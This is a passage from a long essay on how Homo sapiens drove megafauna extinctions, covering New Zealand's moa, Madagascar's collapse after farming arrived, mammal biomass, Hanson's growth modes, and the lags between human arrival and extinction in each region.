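Holdaway and colleagues concluded in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) that New Zealand had no more than 2,000 people before moa vanished from the habitable parts of the eastern South Island. That is about one person per 100 square kilometres, a fortieth of the density of Martin's advancing front. A group of 500 founders growing at 1% a year would reach 2,000 after about 140 years, so the estimate is compatible with the larger founding group that Tomlinson and colleagues inferred.

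Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, in *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, simulated six species of moa to test whether more careful hunting could have saved them. They estimate that people took only 4% to 6% of the birds and 2.5% to 12% of the eggs each year. By the hunting calculation in the first section, a population of 60,000 slow-breeding birds hunted at 4% to 6% a year would fall to one bird after roughly 200 to 310 years, without counting the eggs taken.

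In the simulations, moa survived only if people stayed out of at least half the country and took just 1% of the birds a year elsewhere. Tomlinson and colleagues consider this implausible. One village that spared its local birds would have made little difference, and nobody could have counted the moa left across two large islands. The settlers therefore probably dominated the moa without being able to control their numbers.

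### The moa before people, and the eagle that ate them

DNA evidence suggests that moa were not in decline when people reached New Zealand. Earlier genetic evidence had hinted at a decline, and Science News' *Giant moa thrived before people reached New Zealand* mentions disease and volcanic eruptions as possible causes. In *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization*, Allentoft, Heller and colleagues (2014) analysed DNA from 281 moa of four species, most of which had lived in the 4,000 years before the extinction. A long decline should have left the later birds with less genetic variety, but the team found no such loss in any of the species. They concluded that the populations were large and stable until they suddenly disappeared. All the birds came from five neighbouring fossil deposits, so the result is less certain for the rest of the country.

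The extinction was too fast to reduce the moa's genetic diversity much. If a moa generation lasted 15 years, the 200 years of the extinction covered about 13 generations. By the formula in the Neanderthal section, even a population of 500 breeding birds would have lost just 1.3% of its genetic diversity in that time. The DNA therefore could not have revealed the rapid decline after people came, although it rules out a long decline before then.

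The last moa probably lived in cold, mountainous areas. Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues simulated six moa species in *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia* and found that all six retreated to such places. These areas were poor moa habitat, but people reached them last and used them least. New Zealand's surviving flightless birds live in the same refuges today.

Before people arrived, the moa's only predator was Haast's eagle. According to *Biomechanics of raptorial dorsiflexion and tensile material properties*, it was one of the two largest members ever described of the order that includes hawks and eagles. Mongabay's *Blame humans* (2014) reports that scientists think the eagle disappeared soon after people had hunted out its prey. This is mostly inferred from the eagle's diet, but the inference is reasonable. An eagle specialised in killing very large birds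 would have had little else to eat, so people could have caused its extinction even if they never hunted it.

Moa had evolved without ground predators and were probably easy to approach. In *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026) looked for traits that predicted which of the world's birds died out before 1500. In their model, a 10-kilogram island species had an 89% chance of extinction, and a 100-gram island species had a 13% chance. Flightless birds had a 27% chance, compared with about 10% for birds that could fly.

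Brain size relative to body size made no significant difference. However, the team had brain measurements for only about 4% of the extinct species and estimated the rest from close relatives, so they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a somewhat cleverer moa that was just as heavy and bred just as slowly probably would not have survived.

### When people reached Madagascar

Madagascar once had lemurs the size of gorillas, giant tortoises, elephant birds three metres tall and pygmy hippos. All its native animals heavier than 10 kilograms are now extinct, as Hixon, Douglass and colleagues (2021) note in *Late Holocene spread of pastoralism coincides with endemic megafaunal extinction on Madagascar*. Researchers broadly agree on when these animals became scarce, but their estimates of when people arrived range from more than 10,000 years ago to little more than 1,000.

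The oldest possible evidence of people on Madagascar is a set of elephant bird bones, more than 10,000 years old, on which James Hansford and colleagues reported cut marks in 2018. Critics argue that the marks are natural or that careless excavators made them much later. No one has found a campsite or stone tool of similar age on the island.

Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* and conclude that foragers probably arrived more than 4,000 years ago. They rely partly on stone tools from Lakaton'i Anja, a rock shelter in the far north. Luminescence dating puts the lowest layers with tools at over 4,000 years old, but radiocarbon dates on charcoal from the site don't match. Godfrey and colleagues trust the luminescence dates because they get older with depth. The charcoal dates are out of order, which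 suggests that the charcoal moved. Satellite images have also revealed coastal sites that may be more than 3,000 years old, but nobody has excavated them.

New dates put some disputed chopped hippo bones from the southwest at about 3,500 and 1,600 years old. Godfrey and colleagues take this as evidence that foragers hunted large animals there for thousands of years. But *Cutmarked bone of drought-tolerant extinct megafauna deposited with traces of fire*, which describes excavations at three ponds on the southwest coast, reports no evidence of several millennia of hunting. A few marked bones may show that people were present, but not that hunting continued between those dates.

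The evidence is firmer from about 2,000 years ago. Almost all dates from excavated fishing settlements on the southwest coast fall between 2,000 and 1,500 years ago, and Hixon and colleagues assume that people had arrived by 2,000 to 1,600 years ago. Genetic studies trace today's Malagasy people mainly to migrants who came from Southeast Asia over 2,000 years ago and from Africa about 1,500 years ago. Researchers have detected no DNA from any earlier inhabitants, so they may have died out, like the Ranis people in Europe.

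The table shows how much the lag depends on which evidence researchers accept. It assumes that the collapse happened 1,000 years ago.

| Starting point | Years ago | Lag in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-marked elephant bird bones | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Stone tools at Lakaton'i Anja | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Oldest redated hippo bone | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Arrival that Hixon and colleagues assume | 2,000 to 1,600 | 1,000 to 600 |
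| First farming villages | 1,300 | 300 |

### Cattle, crops and the collapse

Madagascar's large animals became scarce soon after farming and herding arrived. To date the collapse, researchers counted the remains of extinct and surviving species, compared the ratio between them before and after a series of possible dates, and looked for the date at which it changed most. For the island as a whole, the largest change came between about 1,250 and 1,050 years ago. Separate regional estimates are around 1,100 years ago for the southwest and 1,000 years ago for the northwest.

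Hixon and colleagues tested whether livestock arrived early enough to have contributed to the extinctions. They dated bones of cattle, sheep, goats and bushpigs from southern and western Madagascar and compared the results with dates for the extinct animals. The oldest cow and sheep lived between 1,060 and 960 years ago, while the last known hippo in the region lived between 980 and 930 years ago and the last known giant ruffed lemur between 900 and 740. All the introductions and regional extinctions probably happened within 500 years.

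In 2019 Laurie Godfrey and colleagues proposed that the change from foraging to herding and farming caused the collapse. On this account, the foragers were too few to do much harm. Farmers and herders kept hunting but also cleared and burned forest, and their more reliable food supply let the population grow. Foragers who deplete their game go hungry, so they have a reason to hold back, and their numbers fall if they don't. Herders who eat wild meat to supplement their diet have much less reason to stop, and cattle and rice can sustain their numbers after the wild animals are gone, as smaller game sustained the hunters in Alroy's simulation.

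Livestock may also have competed with the native animals for food. Hixon and colleagues found similar carbon and nitrogen isotope ratios in the bones of goats, tortoises and hippos, which suggests that they ate similar plants or lived in similar habitats. This overlap would have caused competition only where food was short, and isotopes can't show whether it was.

Butchered bones are rare and scattered until about 1,200 years ago, after which they are concentrated at sites near water. By about 800 years ago, the animal remains at such sites come entirely from species that still exist. This sequence fits the farming hypothesis well, but a growing population would also leave more butchered bones even if each person hunted no more than before.

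Some species survived for centuries after the collapse. Radiocarbon dates show that at least nine of the extinct species were still alive after the year 1000, and Godfrey and colleagues find some 19th- and 20th-century eyewitness accounts of hippos credible, though most are hard to check. About 80% of the dated bones come from the dry part of the island, where bone preserves better, so late survivors in the wet forests could easily be missing from the fossil record. Some species may have been functionally extinct, meaning too rare to recover or play their part in the ecosystem, long before the last animal died.

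### What the caves show about drought

The main alternative is that Madagascar dried out. In one version, an island-wide drought that peaked about 950 years ago caused the extinctions. Stalagmites provide a good test because their thin layers record both rainfall and vegetation. Oxygen isotopes in each layer indicate how much rain fell, and carbon isotopes indicate which plants grew above the cave, since tropical grasses contain more carbon-13 than trees.

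At Anjohibe cave in the northwest, the climate was fairly wet from 1,600 years ago until at least the end of the first millennium. Between about 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, the carbon value rose by 10.5 parts per thousand while the oxygen value barely changed. Grassland therefore replaced woodland within a century, without a drought. Farmers and herders had recently arrived in the north, and lake sediments from the wetter parts of the island contain more charcoal from this period, so people probably burned the forest.

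Drought did affect the southwest. At Asafora cave, rainfall fell sharply from about 1,700 years ago, and a severe drought lasted from about 1,600 to 900 years ago. Some large animals declined there before any livestock arrived. At two sites, dung fungus spores fell before charcoal increased, as at Lynch's Crater in Australia. The palaeoecologist David Burney hypothesised that hunters started this sequence by killing the big plant-eaters. But lakes in the region were also turning salty and trees were dying, so Godfrey and colleagues think drought explains the early decline better than hunting does.

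They doubt that drought alone killed off the animals, because the same species had survived droughts at least as bad. During this one, herders with cattle and hunting dogs began using the same scarce water as the wild animals. As in Australia, people may have prevented the animals from recovering. The cave records are strong evidence against an island-wide drought, but they come from only a few caves and can't show how many southwestern animals would have recovered without people.

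### Why the two islands differed

If people reached Madagascar 4,000 years ago, they lived there for about 3,000 years without doing much lasting harm, then helped to destroy most of its large animals within a few centuries. In the meantime, people there had acquired cattle, rice, iron tools and trading partners across the Indian Ocean, all products of cumulative culture. Nothing suggests that they had also become more intelligent. The extinctions came about 300 years after the first farming villages, a lag not much longer than New Zealand's. If the critics are right that people arrived much later, there was no long period of coexistence to explain, and the contrast between the islands largely disappears.

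Hunters can cause a rapid extinction without livestock, as they did in New Zealand. The settlers came from farming societies, but the South Island was mostly too cold for their crops, and moa were an essential food there. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* suggests that the settlers either brought no chickens or soon lost them, because large native animals were so easy to hunt. Foraging therefore isn't always harmless, and the early foragers of Madagascar must have differed from the moa hunters in some other way.

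The most obvious difference is population growth. Madagascar covers about 590,000 square kilometres, so it would have needed about 5,900 people to reach the density at which moa died out. A founding group of 100 would reach that number in 3,000 years by growing only 0.14% a year on average. The forager population must have grown even more slowly, or died out and been replaced by new arrivals, unless Madagascar's animals were harder to exterminate than moa. They may well have been, because they lived alongside crocodiles and a giant relative of the fosa, a catlike predator, and so were probably warier of an approaching hunter than moa were.

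The growth of farming populations on Madagascar coincided with the mixing of people from Africa and Southeast Asia, and researchers can't yet separate the effect of livestock and burning from that of the number of people. In New Zealand, the loss of moa eventually affected the people who hunted them. Bunbury and colleagues found that the South Island's population stopped growing around 1340 and shrank between 1380 and 1420, as the moa disappeared and the climate cooled, while the population of the North Island, where crops grew well, kept growing. By the time this limited hunting, the moa were already too scarce to recover.

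## Farming and industry: from skilled hunters to control of the planet

Hunters did a great deal of damage for their numbers. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals have declined by 85% since the rise of humans* estimates that fewer than 5 million people were alive when the megafauna disappeared. But there is no sign that they intended any of these extinctions, and they probably couldn't have prevented them. By contrast, health workers set out in the 1960s to exterminate smallpox and had eliminated it by 1980. This was an act of control, because governments could have chosen to leave the virus alone.

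By 12,000 years ago, hunters in many places had some influence over their surroundings through burning vegetation and spreading useful plants. Neanderthals may have altered landscapes much earlier, though *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* reports that researchers lack tools for separating the effects of hominins from those of climate and grazing animals. People gained control over which species lived where through farming, and over most of the planet only in the last two centuries.

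### Farmers, states and fuel

*Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* places the lasting shift to settled life, farming, inequality, cities and states between 15,000 and 5,000 years ago. That period is about 3% of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. Farming let people influence which plants and animals reproduced. States then organised thousands of strangers to dig canals and fight wars, and fed them with taxes paid in grain. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, mostly for keeping accounts, and later preserved knowledge after everyone who had mastered it had died. Coal, oil and gas removed the limits set by muscle, firewood, wind and water. One 2-gigawatt power station now produces as much power as all the world's wild land mammals use to move about, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025).

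Whether farming made populations grow faster is less clear. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* estimates population from counts of radiocarbon dates and finds long-term growth of about 0.04% a year for most of the last 12,000 years. Societies adopting farming grew no faster than foragers of the same period. At 0.04% a year, 5 million people become about 540 million in 11,700 years, close to the usual estimate of 600 million people in the year 1700.

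European cemeteries, however, suggest that populations grew faster after farming arrived. A population with more births also buries more children, and Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, found that the proportion of young skeletons rose. Radiocarbon dates from Europe also showed faster growth. This evidence and the long-term average growth rate could both be right if farming populations boomed for a few centuries and then crashed, because the crashes would lower the average.

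Farmers could displace foragers while still a minority. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* models the process in Denmark, Japan and Iberia, and infers that foragers began to suffer noticeably once there was about one farmer for every five to ten foragers. Both groups were *Homo sapiens*, so this replacement, like the extinctions on Madagascar, did not require a difference in intelligence.

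### How much land people used

Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues (2021), in *People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years*, divided the land outside Antarctica into 1.4 million hexagons of about 96 square kilometres and classified each at 60 dates. They called a hexagon "wild" if it had no inhabitants, crops, pasture or towns, "intensive" if crops, pasture and towns covered at least a fifth of it, and "cultured" if it fell in between.

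By this measure, people already lived on 72.5% of the land in 10,000 BC. In 2017, 51% of the land was intensive, 30% was cultured and 19% was wild, so wild land had shrunk by less than nine percentage points in 12,000 years. Most of the change came from people using inhabited land more heavily. It accelerated in the late 19th century and levelled off by the mid-20th. Ellis and colleagues attribute the levelling off to new farming methods that produced more food from the same fields.

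The 72.5% figure is a poor measure of control. If 5 million people had lived on that much land, each 96-square-kilometre hexagon would have held about five of them on average. Ellis and colleagues treat inhabited land as land that people shaped, and they cite good evidence of burning and planting, but five people have limited power over an area that large.

The early figures also come from the HYDE 3.2 model, which estimates where people lived before censuses existed. The previous version classed 82% of land as still wild in 6000 BC. Ellis and his co-authors think that even the new version underestimates early settlement, since it shows nearly half of North America as uninhabited in 10,000 BC. Regional work suggests that farming spread slowly. *Early to Mid-Holocene land use transitions in South Asia* finds that foraging was still the region's main land use 6,000 years ago.

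### The weight of mammals

Biomass, the combined weight of all the members of a group, allows comparison between animals of very different sizes. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and measured biomass by carbon content. Humans contained about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion, so wild mammals made up about 4% of the total. Domestic poultry had two or three times the biomass of wild birds.

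*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more detailed estimate in living weight, which is about six times the weight of the carbon in the animals' bodies. It puts wild land mammals at 20 million tonnes (95% range 13 to 38) and marine mammals at 40 million (20 to 80), compared with 630 million for livestock and 390 million for people. Existing animal counts supplied about half of the wild total, and a machine-learning model trained on those counts supplied the rest.

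Luca Santini and colleagues objected to this reliance on reported population totals. They instead multiplied local population densities by the area of each species' range, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of wild land mammals. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method gives totals that are too high, because researchers tend to study animals in places where the animals are common. The method would mean, for example, that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people in Australia by 20 to 1. Even if wild land mammals weighed 55 million tonnes, people and livestock would still make up about 95% of the weight of mammals on land.

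The table adds estimates for earlier dates, in millions of tonnes. In 2025 Greenspoon's team reconstructed mammal biomass since 1850. The 1850 figure for people and livestock follows from Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025), which reports that wild species then made up around half of all mammal biomass.

| Date | Wild land mammals | Wild marine mammals | People and livestock | Source |
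| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | – | almost none | Our World in Data |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | – | – | Our World in Data |
| 1850 | 70 | 130 | about 200 | Weizmann Institute of Science, Nautilus |
| Recent | 20 | 40 | 1,020 | Greenspoon and colleagues |

At face value, the estimates put half of the loss of wild land mammals since 100,000 years ago after 1850. The period that included most of the megafauna extinctions accounts for only 30 of the 100 million tonnes lost. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different methods and nobody counted the world's wild mammals in 1850 or during the ice age. Bar-On and his co-authors call values from before human influence "very difficult to estimate accurately", and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes people who repeat them for ignoring the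 uncertainty. If the oldest figure is too low and the later ones are about right, early hunters caused a larger share of the loss than these figures suggest.

Biomass is also an imperfect measure of dominance. In total, termites weigh about as much as people, and livestock weigh more. The mammal figures are evidence of control mainly because people decide how many cattle and pigs there are.

### What happened to other species

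Cattle make up about 420 million of the 630 million tonnes of livestock. Their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Measured by total weight, the domesticated animals have done far better than the wild ones, although weight doesn't measure how well they live. Dogs weigh as much in total as all wild land mammals, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023).

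A domesticated species also depends on people continuing to want it. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars took over their work. Owners stopped breeding replacements, though no one had set out to get rid of horses.

Other species have prospered without anyone planning it. Rats and house mice spread around the world in people's ships and grain stores. White-tailed deer and wild boar now have the largest total mass of any wild land mammals, partly because of human activity, and people in some areas treat them as pests. These species are exceptions. *Long-lasting effects of historical land use on the current distribution of mammals* reports that mammals' ranges have generally shrunk over the last 12,000 years, at a rate related to body size.

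Whaling shows both how far human control extends and how late it came. Industrial hunting, mainly in the mid-20th century, was a major reason the total weight of marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million. Governments banned commercial hunting of the great whales about 40 years ago, while many were still alive. Moa hunters had no comparable way to stop one another. The ban helped stop the decline, but the whales have so far recovered only partially.

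### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to describe this whole history with a few growth rates. He looked for periods in which estimated world product, the value of everything people produce, doubled at a steady pace. His preferred model has three such periods.

| Mode | Doubling time in years | When it became the largest part of the economy |
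| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 | AD 2020 |

Farming therefore grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. To combine an old mode of size *x* with a new one of size *y*, Hanson used the formula

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

The economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger when *a* is large, but when *a* is close to zero, the two modes reinforce each other and the change takes much longer. The best-fitting value for farming was 2.4, perhaps because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, which is consistent with better farming freeing workers for factories and factories making better farm tools. Hanson also suggested that a still faster mode could follow, and AI forecasters have since taken up the idea.

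For the hunting figure, Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million around 750,000 BC. Growth from 10,000 people to the roughly 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BC takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The result depends almost entirely on the populations at the start and end of the period, so the population could have boomed and crashed many times in between.

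Later figures are only slightly better. Most come from a 1978 atlas of population history, and Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls its pre-1500 numbers for most countries "little more than guesses". The economist Brad De Long calculated world product for those centuries from population, so it is not an independent measurement.

If the radiocarbon results are right and foragers as well as farmers grew at 0.04% a year after the ice age, foragers were already growing more than a hundred times faster than in Hanson's hunting mode. Something other than farming, such as a warmer and steadier climate, may have started the second mode. Part of the difference could come from the method, since *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* notes that correcting for the loss of older remains lowers the estimated growth rate.

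The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is an extrapolation from Hanson's model, which treats the present as the middle of a slow transition, so growth should still be speeding up. His formula implies that world product should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, according to figures from Open Philanthropy. David Roodman, who wrote that analysis, sees no need for separate modes and argues that growth has tended to speed up continuously as the economy became larger. The early data can't settle the disagreement, but growth became enormously faster in both accounts.

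### Did people's brains change?

Most of this rise in power happened without any known large change in individual brains. The human population has grown about 1,600-fold in 12,000 years, while brains have stayed about the same size or perhaps shrunk slightly. The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain in about six generations, too few for much evolution. Farming also began independently in places as far apart as China, New Guinea and Mexico, so it can't have depended on a recent mutation in one population.

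Recent genetic work complicates this account. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from the past 18,000 years and found that natural selection had changed the frequency of many hundreds of gene variants over the last 10,000 years. Combinations of variants that predict higher scores on measures of cognitive performance today became more common. The paper reports changes of about one standard deviation in such combinations.

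If such a combination explains about a tenth of the variation in test scores, a shift of one standard deviation in it predicts that scores rise by only √0.1, or about a third of a standard deviation. Researchers also found the links between genes and scores in people from industrial societies, and these links may not have held for Bronze Age farmers. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* notes that researchers don't yet know what made each variant useful in prehistory.

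The direction of cause is also uncertain. The anthropologist John Hawks had earlier argued that population growth sped up human evolution by supplying more mutations. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, he says the new results confirm his model. If he is right, farming caused some of the genetic change. The study rules out the claim that people stopped evolving, but a modest shift in one part of the world can't explain states in Mexico and Peru or the sudden growth of industry. Stored knowledge, larger populations and better organisation explain them much better.

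### A biological threshold

The opposing view is that the decisive change in the brain came earlier, and that farming and industry followed once conditions allowed. Hanson himself writes that economic growth seems to have "awaited" a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Chimpanzees have had as long as people to invent farming and have not done so. On this view, stored knowledge is an incomplete explanation for human power, because people first needed brains capable of using it.

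Henrich's model of skill loss shows how a small biological change could have had large effects. With 1,000 learners, a skill improves only if α/β (how hard it is to copy) is below about 7.49. Lowering α/β from 7.6 to 7.4 turns slow decay into slow improvement, so a species that became less than 3% better at copying could go from losing its techniques to accumulating them. But with α/β still at 7.6, an increase from 1,000 learners to 1,200 would also be enough. The model therefore allows for a biological threshold but gives no reason to think that the final change was biological.

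A threshold explains why people and not chimpanzees came to control the planet, but it doesn't explain the timing. Even by the latest estimate, the human brain reached its present shape more than 20,000 years before farming began. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible in the ice age because the climate changed too abruptly and low carbon dioxide slowed plant growth. If so, people may have been capable of farming long before the climate allowed it. Neanderthals might have been capable of it too, but they disappeared some 28,000 years before the climate stabilized.

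## What the cases have in common and where they differ

*Homo sapiens* was the newcomer in all these cases, but the time from arrival to effect varied widely. The table gives each lag in years and in 29-year generations. Where researchers disagree about a date, it shows the full range.

| Case | People arrive (years ago) | Effect (years ago) | Lag in years | Generations | Likely mechanism | How secure the dates are |
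| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Homo sapiens* within Africa | 300,000 (oldest fossils) | Lasting exit, 70,000–50,000 | 230,000–250,000 | 7,900–8,600 | Slow growth in shared skills and contact | Exit date disputed |
| Neanderthals, all of Europe | 47,000–45,000 | Gone by 40,000 | 5,000–7,000 | 170–240 | Larger, better connected groups of newcomers | Good, apart from one disputed earlier tooth |
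| Neanderthals, France and northern Spain | 42,500 | Gone by 41,000–39,500 | 1,400–2,900 | 48–100 | As above | Fair; depends on who made which tools |
| Southwestern Australia | 48,000 | Dung spores collapse, 45,000–43,100 | 3,000–5,000 | 100–170 | Light hunting of slow breeders | Fair; near the radiocarbon limit |
| Sahul as a whole | 65,000–47,000 | Extinctions, 46,400–42,100 | 600–22,900 | 20–790 | Hunting, perhaps with drought | Poor, especially the arrival |
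| North America | 23,500–13,050 | Collapse under way by 12,900 | 150–10,600 | 5–370 | Hunting and abrupt climate change | Extinction good, arrival disputed |
| Patagonia | 15,300–13,300 | Extinctions, 12,300 | 1,000–3,000 | 34–100 | Hunting and warming | Fairly good |
| Madagascar | 10,000–1,600 | Collapse, 1,000 | 600–9,000 | 20–310 | Herding, burning and hunting | Collapse good, arrival disputed |
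| New Zealand | AD 1235–1260 | Moa gone by AD 1440–1445 | 180–210 | 6–7 | Hunting and egg collecting | Good |
| Control of most of the planet | 70,000–50,000 (exit from Africa) | Last 200 years | 50,000–70,000 | 1,700–2,400 | Farming, states and fossil fuels | End secure, start disputed |

The longest lags outside Africa and Europe depend on disputed early evidence, such as the Madjedbebe tools or the cut-marked bones from Madagascar. Even if the latest arrival date is right in every region, the lags range from 150 years in North America to about 5,000 in Europe. Some of this difference comes from geography, since people needed longer to spread across a continent than across New Zealand.

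### Why the speeds differed

The people who settled New Zealand eliminated their largest prey in about 200 years, while those who settled Australia more than 40,000 years earlier probably took thousands. The two groups had about the same brains, so individual cognition alone can't explain the difference in speed.

Cognition may still have been necessary for any of this. Earlier humans hunted elephants for hundreds of thousands of years without causing losses on this scale. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the higher population density and changing culture of *Homo sapiens*. Culture also differed between the later cases, so a collective cognitive advantage could have affected the speed even though individual brains did not.

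Slow breeding explains which animals died out better than how quickly they did. Every region with heavy losses had slow-breeding giants. But in Surovell's simulation, hunters took only 514 years to eliminate prey that could multiply 28 times as fast as moa. When Surovell varied all the settings, the human population's growth rate predicted the time to extinction better than any other setting, including the prey's breeding rate.

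The naivety of prey can't explain the differences in speed either. The animals of Australia, the Americas and New Zealand had all evolved without human hunters, but their lags differed greatly.

Growth in the number of newcomers is the best single explanation. Suppose a founding group must become 100 times larger before it kills animals faster than they breed. At a growth rate of *r* a year, this takes

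ln(100)/*r* years

At 3.4% a year, the rate in Martin's model of the Americas, a population grows a hundredfold in about 135 years. At 0.04%, the long-term average that researchers estimate from radiocarbon dates, it takes about 11,500 years. Realistic growth rates could therefore explain almost the whole range of regional lags. But nobody has measured how fast the first Australians or Americans multiplied. Researchers often infer slow growth from a long lag, and using that slow growth to explain the lag would be circular.

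Technology probably mattered mainly because it supported more people. Moa hunters needed no special weapons. Svenning and colleagues note that kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years, so efficient hunters and large animals could share a continent for a long time. Climate stress may have shortened the lag in Patagonia, but the extinction in New Zealand was the fastest of all and happened without comparable climate stress.

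A change in way of life best explains the late collapse on Madagascar, and some evidence from other islands fits the same pattern. Julien Louys and colleagues examined every island with a record of human habitation in the last 2.6 million years and found that the arrival of humans or their relatives often had little effect (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, *Past Humans Not the Cause of Island Extinctions*, 2021). They concluded that visible damage to islands came only with the large changes in technology, population and behaviour of the last 12,000 years (quoted in Cardini, *Destructive by nature?*, 2025).

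Some islands are exceptions. Live Science's *Hobbits and other early humans not 'destructive agents' of extinction, scientists find* reports that an elephant-like stegodon, a giant stork and the small-bodied human *Homo floresiensis* all disappeared from Flores soon after *Homo sapiens* arrived. According to *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization*, Mediterranean islands lost 88.9% of their endemic mammals (those found nowhere else) around the time hunter-gatherers settled them. So island extinctions don't require farming or herding. Both let an island feed more people, but abundant game can also support more hunters for a while, until they deplete it.

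### What died out, and where

At least 151 species of mammal heavier than 45 kilograms have died out in the last 50,000 years, according to Aarhus University's *The evidence is mounting*. The database behind this figure goes back 129,000 years, so a few of them may have disappeared earlier. The losses depended strongly on size. If we leave out species found only on islands, the counts that Svenning and colleagues give imply the following:

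| Body weight | Species | Extinct | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 kg | 3,705 | 27 | 0.7% |
| 1–22 kg | 784 | 25 | 3% |
| 22–45 kg | 86 | 18 | 21% |
| 45–100 kg | 98 | 31 | 32% |
| 100–500 kg | 119 | 65 | 55% |
| 500–1,000 kg | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 48 | 40 | 83% |

Their separate, more recent list of plant-eaters above a tonne has 57 species, of which only 11 survive. Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) points out that large mammals were no more vulnerable than small ones during earlier climate upheavals of the last 66 million years, although we might expect large animals to suffer most from any disaster because they breed slowly.

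Australia lost 88% of its large-mammal genera, South America 83%, North America 72%, Eurasia 35% and Africa 21%. Australia and the Americas had no humans of any kind before *Homo sapiens*.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, tested this pattern on a finer scale. They divided the world into 229 regions, mostly countries, and calculated the share of mammal species above 10 kilograms that each had lost. They sorted the regions by human history, separating sub-Saharan Africa, areas that earlier humans had reached, and areas where *Homo sapiens* were the first humans. This classification predicted the losses much better than changes in temperature and rainfall did. Adding climate improved the prediction only slightly, and losses were linked to climate only in Eurasia.

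However, the 229 regions are not independent tests, because the three categories nearly follow continental boundaries. Any other difference between continents, such as how well their animals could run or fight, could look like an effect of human history.

Dates provide a second global test. Our World in Data says that extinctions closely followed people's arrival, but the ranges it gives for Australia are too wide to show this. People arrived there 65,000 to 44,000 years ago and the extinctions probably came 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, so they could have begun 6,000 years before anyone arrived or ended 25,000 years afterwards. The order of the extinctions is more convincing, because Australia lost its megafauna tens of thousands of years before the Americas did, and Madagascar and New Zealand lost theirs much later still.

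### People or climate

The best argument against climate as the sole cause is that the same kinds of animals had survived many earlier ice ages. Ice ages have recurred roughly every 100,000 years for about a million years. Svenning and colleagues cite evidence that some earlier ones were colder and had larger ice sheets, and that abrupt temperature swings were also common during them. These changes caused extinctions, but mainly among other groups, such as European trees and Atlantic molluscs. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million before vanishing from both.

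If climate alone had caused one great wave of extinctions in the last ten ice ages, the chance that it fell in the ice age when *Homo sapiens* spread around the world would be one in ten, which is suggestive but not decisive. The staggered extinction dates make the coincidence much less likely, because climate would also have had to cause extinctions in each region only when or after people reached it.

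Supporters of a climate explanation reply that each ice age was different, and that a particular sequence of drying or warming could have been worse for one region than the global record suggests, as Hocknull and colleagues argue for eastern Australia. They also point out that the older fossil record is less complete, so researchers could have missed earlier losses. That may be true of individual species but not of whole groups, since we know that many kinds of giant animal were still alive at the start of the last ice age.

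Some declines did coincide with changes in climate. Spores from dung fungi became less abundant in southeastern Brazil between 15,000 and 11,000 years ago, as the climate was becoming wetter, and at a site 3,000 metres up in the Peruvian Andes during a similar change. At another Andean site, 1,000 metres higher, they declined 13,000 to 12,300 years ago without any obvious climatic event. Svenning and colleagues regard such coincidences as inevitable, because the climate changed so often that almost any decline would happen close to a change.

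Models of where animals could have lived have the same weakness as the Neanderthal habitat maps. These models have estimated that the area suitable for woolly mammoths shrank sharply as the ice age ended, but hunters may already have eliminated mammoths from other places with a suitable climate.

Climate change most plausibly contributed to the extinctions together with people. In a 2025 model by Timmermann, Venugopal and Raia, extinction requires hunting, and climate change speeds it up. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review of these and much older extinctions, also finds evidence that environmental change made species more vulnerable. Cardini argues that people would still have been decisive if most of the animals would have survived the change without them, as they had survived earlier changes.

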